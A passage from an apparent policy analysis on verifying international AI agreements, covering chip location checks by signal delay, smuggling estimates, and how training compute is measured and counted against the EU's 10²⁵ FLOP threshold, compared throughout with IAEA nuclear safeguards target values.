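Sending signals to the chips to check their location would avoid most of the site visits. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be. Satellite positioning isn't suitable because GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

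Light travels 300 km in one millisecond, enough for a round trip of 150 km each way. A chip that responds to a landmark within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 km from it. If the landmark is in Johor in southern Malaysia, such a response shows that the chip is not in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Johor. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the real limit is nearer 1,000 km.

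A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer. A chip that is where it should be may therefore fail the test, but a chip in China can't appear to be in Johor unless someone has copied its key. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommended combining the checks with a central chip registry.

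In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also from IAPS, Avellar (2026) warns that delay checks reveal little about chips still in shipment or in a warehouse, since they are not running. Video inspections could cover these chips, but an operator might stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. Avellar suggests using delay checks routinely and sending inspectors only where something looks wrong.

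A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in another country. If 1% of a million chips are unresponsive on an ordinary day, that is 10,000 chips, nearly three significant quantities, and any diverted chips would be among them. Huizenga's amendment allows for a rule requiring exporters to report chips whose location they can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs. The usual share of unresponsive chips is another candidate for a target value, because a smaller share leaves less room to hide diverted chips.

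### Chips that nobody declared

All of these checks start from the state's own list of chips. If a state declares 100,000 chips and keeps another 20,000 in an unlisted building, an inspector could verify every declared chip and find nothing wrong. The N in the sampling formula counts only declared chips, so the result would be the same if the state had hidden 200,000.

Finding such chips requires information from somewhere else. One possibility is a balance like the one for plutonium:

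Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found

For a single company, purchases take the place of production. Epoch AI cites a press investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, or 30 significant quantities. The gap is too large to be a counting error, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could be in transit or at another site. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law.

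The balance works only if production and sales records identify the true buyer. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could have counted every chip correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. Even if each chip were equivalent to only a tenth of an H100, together they would amount to 54 significant quantities.

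Other sources don't depend on the state's own records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among its layers of verification, along with devices on the chips and sensors in the data centre. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden site, but a lack of whistleblowers doesn't show that there are no hidden sites, and no standard deviation describes how reliable whistleblowers are.

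### How well outsiders can estimate the total

Without a registry, the number of AI chips in the world has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts their total computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. The figure covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates the revenue from each chip model, mostly from the company's comments on its earnings, and converts it into units using reported and estimated prices.

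An error in the assumed price causes an error in the estimated count. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents. If the assumed price were 5% too low, this estimate would be about 150,000 too high, or 40 significant quantities, and repeating the mistake each quarter would add to the error. The five companies together sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, or about one significant quantity every two hours.

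One significant quantity, 3,700 chips, is 0.025% of the world stock of 15 million. To detect its loss from a world balance with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the standard deviation of the balance must be 3,700 / 3.29 = 1,125 chips, or 0.0075% of the stock, compared with 0.03% for the hypothetical plutonium plant. Estimates from revenue and prices will not come near this precision, but makers who count their own chips could reach it.

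Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. It stressed that this was an extrapolation from known cases. The table gives the intervals as Epoch AI reports them, with a significant quantity (SQ) taken as 3,700 H100s:

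| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Median and interval in SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 28 (4 to 162) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 122 (52 to 351) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million | 179 (79 to 431) |

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then assumes that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be about 350,000 if 80% has come to light and 2.8 million if 10% has, before any discount for allegations that turn out to be false.

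On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side, which looks like good agreement.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as agreement between an operator and an inspector is weak evidence when they share a calibration. Some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The three estimates in the table are not independent either, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for counting sellers. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

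### Which rows could be filled

A table of target values for chips would have some rows that its authors could complete now and others that no expert group could fill:

| Row | What the value would give | Could experts fill it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a declared site, full count | Difference between list and count | Yes, zero |
| Computing power of each model | Conversion into H100-equivalents | Yes, once the parties choose a measure |
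| Location by signal delay | Greatest possible distance | Yes, 150 km per millisecond of round trip |
| Wrong entries in an honest register | Share of entries that fail a check | Provisionally, from trial inspections |
| Chips that don't answer | Share silent on an ordinary day | Provisionally, from systems such as Fleet Intelligence |
| Retired and failed chips | Yearly share, by model and age | Only roughly, from a life of three to six years |
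| Chips produced | Difference between makers' records and the registry | Only with the makers' records |
| World stock, estimated from sales | Standard deviation of the total | No |
| Chips outside any register | Standard deviation of the total | No |

The rows marked provisional are like the IAEA's prospective values, and experts could improve them in the same way, by collecting pairs of register entries and inspection results. Data from many sites would show how often entries are wrong at a typical site and how much that rate varies between sites. The American rules might produce some of these data as a by-product, but only for exported chips.

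More data would also narrow the estimates of undeclared chips, but these estimates still could not have target values, because their error depends mainly on how much smugglers have hidden rather than on how well someone carries out a known procedure. Smugglers also change their methods when investigators discover the old ones.

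## Could target values be agreed for measurements of computing work?

A chip register shows how much computing a site could do, but a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the computing used to train one model. Training compute is a bulk quantity, like the plutonium in a tank. It can't be counted item by item as chips can, so someone has to calculate it from other measurements, each of which has an error.

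The developer can calculate a training run's computing work from the time the chips ran or from the model's design. An outsider can also use electricity meters or counters built into the chips. These methods can be compared using a hypothetical training run in which 4,000 H100 chips train a language model for 58 days. The model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is trained on 13.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

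### Chip time and utilisation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers can estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. One formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. With a utilisation of 40%, the invented run comes to

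4,000 × 5.0 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer knows N and L from its logs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the failure rate during a run at about one hardware failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. These interruptions are mostly random, and their effect on the total averages out over two months. The peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet, but it depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so using the wrong format would roughly double or halve the result.

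Utilisation is the main source of error. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% for large runs. In the invented run, 30% would mean 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% would mean 1.0 × 10²⁵. If every value in a range is equally likely, the relative standard deviation around 40% is 14% for the narrower range and 29% for the wider one.

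In one example, the European Commission (2025) estimates a model's computing work at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by multiplying 370,000 hours on H100 chips by their peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the true utilisation was 30%, the true total would be 40% lower than this estimate.

A developer can measure its utilisation instead of assuming it, usually by dividing the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the number it could process at peak speed. But calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which comes from the model's design. When the developer puts the measured utilisation into the formula, the number of chips and their speed cancel out, leaving the design-based estimate, so the two methods agree because they are the same calculation.

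### Counting operations from the design

For most language models, the design-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. For the invented run, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33 × 10¹³ = 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

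The developer knows both inputs almost exactly, so there is very little random error. The systematic error comes from work that the formula leaves out, such as the part that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues found that the formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% less than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and a developer who counts them all would overstate the total many times over.

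The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The simple formula would narrowly fail that test for Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because estimates from chip time usually require a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods for 23 models, in which the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 ± 0.68. A developer with complete logs would probably have a smaller error, since outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

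Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, which is always closer to the smaller number. If a developer calculates 7 × 10²⁴ from the design and 1.4 × 10²⁵ from chip time, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, above it. When the two results differ by a factor of two, that is a reason to find the mistake before averaging them.

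### Electricity

Electricity meters are much more accurate than any estimate of utilisation. Utilities' meters carry an accuracy class, which is the permitted error in percent at normal load. Large industrial customers typically have class 0.2 or 0.5, and homes class 1 or 2. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter on a server with four H100 chips. The meter's stated accuracy is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range, so on a 4,000 W range, a reading of 1,000 W could be off by 2.3 W, or 0.23%. Its relative error is larger at low loads, as with the scales in the IAEA's tables. The socket meter in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) had a maximum error of 3.5%.

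The difficulty is converting energy into operations. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. At 700 W per chip, the 4,000 chips draw 2.8 MW and the building draws 5.5 MW. If the true overhead factor is 1.15 instead of 1.08, the building uses 6% more electricity for the same number of operations. This error is largely systematic, because a building's cooling system stays the same throughout the run.

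Different operations also use different amounts of energy. According to *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an operation on the general-purpose units of a modern chip uses about 18 times as much energy as one on the units that multiply matrices. Moving data in and out of memory uses energy too. In the paper's measurements on A100 chips, runs that took almost the same time differed in energy per chip by a factor of up to 6.6.

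The energy used by a known computing workload can be predicted quite well. Karfakis and colleagues built a model that does this from the workload and the chip's specifications. On servers with several A100 chips, its average error was 3.0% for training and 6.8% for running trained models. On another group's published measurements, the average error was 9.5%. An inspector reading a meter has to do the reverse and infer the work from the energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone limit the possible amount of computing only weakly, and that they limit it much better if the inspector can re-run the declared work. Power readings are therefore more useful for checking a declaration than for estimating the work without one.

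### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's data centre chips contain a power sensor that anyone with access to the server can read. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the sensor readings of more than 70 Nvidia chips with those of an external meter. Nvidia's documentation listed an accuracy of 5 W, but the measured error was 5%, which is 35 W for a chip drawing 700 W. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time.

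The gaps between readings matter most for short tests. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chips provide only about ten new readings a second, which has led researchers to make their test programs run much longer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) mainly uses the chips' counter of total energy, because a power reading averaged over one second can't resolve short events. Over 58 days, calibration matters more than timing. If each of the 4,000 sensors had an independent 5% error, the error in the total would be 5 / √4,000 = 0.08%, but if a shared design fault made them all read 5% low, the total would also be 5% low.

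Other counters record the operations themselves. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the operations and data traffic of 151 runs, and their predictions differed from the counter readings by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100.

These counters record every operation the chip executes, including repeated ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this total hardware FLOP, as opposed to the model FLOP that a design-based estimate gives. Developers often have chips recalculate intermediate results to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips have executed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The gap can be much larger when a chip generates text for only a few users at a time, because it fills its matrices with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues measured up to 64 executed matrix operations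 for every useful one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a trusted processor to each chip. The processor would track how much computing went into each intermediate result and attach a receipt before passing the result on. If this worked, inspectors could treat operations more like countable items, although the designers would still have to avoid counting the same work twice.

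| Method | Inputs | Main random error | Main systematic error | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Chips, hours, peak speed, utilisation | Chip failures | Assumed utilisation | 30–50% or 20–60% as the range for utilisation |
| Model design | Parameters, tokens | Almost none | Work the formula omits | 6% for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Electricity | Meter reading, overheads, energy per operation | Small for a long run | Energy per operation, cooling | Meters 0.2% to 3.5%, energy predicted from known work 3% to 10% |
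| Chip power sensor | Readings from every chip | Gaps between readings | Shared calibration faults | 5% |
| Operation counters | Counts from every chip | Almost none | Repeated and padded operations | 3.3% to 6.6% difference from predictions |

### How to read the 30% margin

The Commission's guidelines let developers use any estimation method as long as, in their "best judgement", the estimate is accurate within 30% of the figure they report. Developers must also document the method, its assumptions and its uncertainties. The 30% margin is the closest thing to an official target value for computing work, but it does not separate random and systematic errors, and the Commission does not say how often the true value may fall outside it.

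If 30% means two standard deviations, one standard deviation is 15%, close to the 14% that comes from guessing utilisation between 30% and 50%. For a declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one standard deviation is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold of 10²⁵ is 1.67 standard deviations above the declared value. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 5% chance that the true total exceeds the threshold. The chance is 20% if 30% means one standard deviation, and 0.6% if it means three.

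A developer that declares 9.9 × 10²⁴ would have a 47% chance of being over the limit on the two-standard-deviation reading. An agreement would have to say whether such a developer counts as below the limit. Requiring 95% confidence that a developer is below the limit would in effect lower it to 8.0 × 10²⁴.

Epoch AI's confidence classes are much wider, because it estimates most models from outside. Its 90% intervals are a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. With a factor of 3, a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ would have a 37% chance of being over the EU threshold. Epoch AI puts even directly reported figures in its top class, so the factor of 3 is an upper limit, not a measured error.

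### Disagreement over what counts

Two people can measure the same computing run perfectly and still get different totals if they count different work. The nuclear tables avoid this problem by stating exactly what each value refers to.

The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The Commission and the Forum also both leave recalculated intermediate results out of the count.

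Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about when to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving this computing out if the data could be reused to train other models, although they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

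Suppose the declared 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP consists of 7.0 × 10²⁴ for pre-training, the main phase of training on large amounts of text, and 1.0 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the later adjustment for particular uses. The developer's chips also did other work on the project, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Work | Amount | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Chip counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | counted | counted | counted |
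| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | counted | counted | counted |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | 2.5 | counted | left out | counted |
| Recalculating intermediate results | 2.0 | left out | left out | counted |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 | left out | left out | counted |
| Total | 14.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

The third column leaves out recalculation because Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's guidance. Even with no measurement error, the model is above the EU threshold by the Commission's rules and below it by those of Erben and colleagues.

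Combining models can create a larger gap between counts. If a developer builds one model out of ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's wording suggests adding the ten together, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues propose counting only the largest, which gives 10²⁵. They admit that developers could abuse this rule, but have seen no evidence of abuse.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why these questions have become more important. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, further training for reasoning, and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Compute rules often leave this work out. A 6% error in the pre-training formula matters little if the rules don't specify whether another 30% counts.

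### Errors that sites share

Regulators might also want to add up the computing work of many sites, for example to check whether declared uses account for all of it. Suppose 25 sites each declare 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2 × 10²⁶ in total. Each estimate has a random error of 5%, and all of them assume the same utilisation, which has an error of 14%. The relative error of the total is

√(5² / 25 + 14²) = 14.0%

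or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 14% were independent at each site, the total would have an error of only 3%. Collecting declarations from more sites would not help, because a shared assumption works like a shared calibration at a plutonium plant. Undeclared work at these sites would have to reach about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nine models at the EU threshold, to be detected with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate.

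One large data centre has the same problem. If 100,000 H100 chips run all year at 35% utilisation, they do 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, and training a model at the EU threshold would take 0.9% of them. Detecting an undeclared model of that size with 95% probability would require a standard deviation of 0.28% for the whole balance, and all the published uncertainties for computing work are much larger than that.

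### What agreement would need

The nuclear target values depend on arrangements that took decades to develop. Only some of them have a counterpart for computing work:

| Requirement | Nuclear material | Computing work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | IAEA tables and glossary | EU and industry guidance that differ on some points |
| Paired results | Over 30 years of operator and inspector measurements | No public inspection data |
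| Reference samples | Certified materials and laboratory comparisons | Research test runs, but no official set |
| Trusted host for confidential data | IAEA | EU AI Office, for the EU only |
| Body that revises the values | IAEA with a network of experts | European Commission, for its own guidelines |

States would also have to agree on a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four set no limit on computing work, and the other four would ban training above levels that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Without an agreed limit, experts could still set achievable target values, but they couldn't work out how precise the measurements need to be.

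Paired results would be the hardest to obtain. A developer's estimates from design and from chip time are not independent, because both come from the developer. For rented chips, the cloud company could provide the second measurement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate how much computing each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper limit on the computing used in any single training run, even if the company doesn't know what the customer is doing. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to provide a second measurement, so an inspector would have to install a meter or re-run part of the work.

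Reference workloads should be easier to supply than nuclear reference materials. An organiser could specify a training program whose number of operations is known by calculation, send it to many data centres and compare their measurements with the known total. Unlike dissolved spent fuel, a program costs almost nothing to copy and doesn't need a shielded container. Karfakis and colleagues used publicly available models for their test runs, so the first reference workloads could be based on those. The organiser would also need runs on thousands of chips, because a test on a few chips doesn't reveal errors from communication between servers.

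In the EU, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and must keep the data it receives confidential. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may therefore be reluctant to report their measurement errors frankly to the Office, as nuclear laboratories might be if the target values were binding.

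The Joint Research Centre might be a better host. It already organises nuclear measurement comparisons such as REIMEP-17, and from September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts on the AI Act, whose work includes the study by Erben and colleagues. But it is part of the Commission, so it would need rules that keep individual results from the enforcement staff. Countries outside the EU would probably also want their own host or an international one. The United States had its own standard method for adding up training compute under a Biden executive order, but that order no longer applies.

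### The case for provisional values

Experts could publish prospective values for computing work, as the IAEA does for new methods. The values below are illustrative relative standard deviations, calculated from published limits on the assumption that every error within the limit is equally likely:

| Method | u(r) | u(s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design, every parameter active | about 0 | 3% | Forum's 5% tolerance |
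| Chip time, utilisation assumed | no value yet | 14% | Epoch AI's range of 30% to 50% |
| Power sensor, single chip | 3% for both together | 3% for both together | Error of 5% found by Yang and colleagues |
| Electricity meter, class 0.5 | 0.3% for both together | 0.3% for both together | Permitted error of the class |

Even rough values like these would show developers that counting from the design is about five times as accurate as guessing the utilisation. The Commission could then reserve its 30% margin for estimates made before training is complete, when the developer doesn't yet know the final number of tokens. A regulator would also have reason to question a developer whose two estimates differ by 50%. ESARDA's first list in 1979 covered only destructive analysis, and a list for computing work could likewise start with the design-based method alone.

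### Objections

One objection is that data centres replace their chips every few years, while some nuclear target values have not changed since 1993. In 2023 a software update changed which power readings Nvidia's chips provide, so a target value for a sensor would have to name the software version as well as the chip.

The objection is strong for sensors and for energy per operation, but much weaker for the design-based method, which doesn't depend on the chip. The problem with that method is that developers keep changing how they train models. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but without a fixed schedule. Continuous review, which the IAEA has now adopted, would suit computing better than revisions at long intervals.

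Another objection is that an operator might falsify the readings. Most of the measurements depend on logs, software or chips that the operator controls, and a target value only describes the errors in honest measurements. Target values for plutonium have the same limitation, which is why the IAEA takes its own measurements. For computing work, inspectors could similarly use meters they control, obtain records from a cloud company and re-run part of the declared work.

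Target values are therefore still worth having despite the risk of falsification, but inspectors should not rely on them alone. A systematic error of 14% gives a dishonest operator much more room to misreport than one of 3%, so an inspector should not accept an assumed utilisation from a developer that could have counted its operations.
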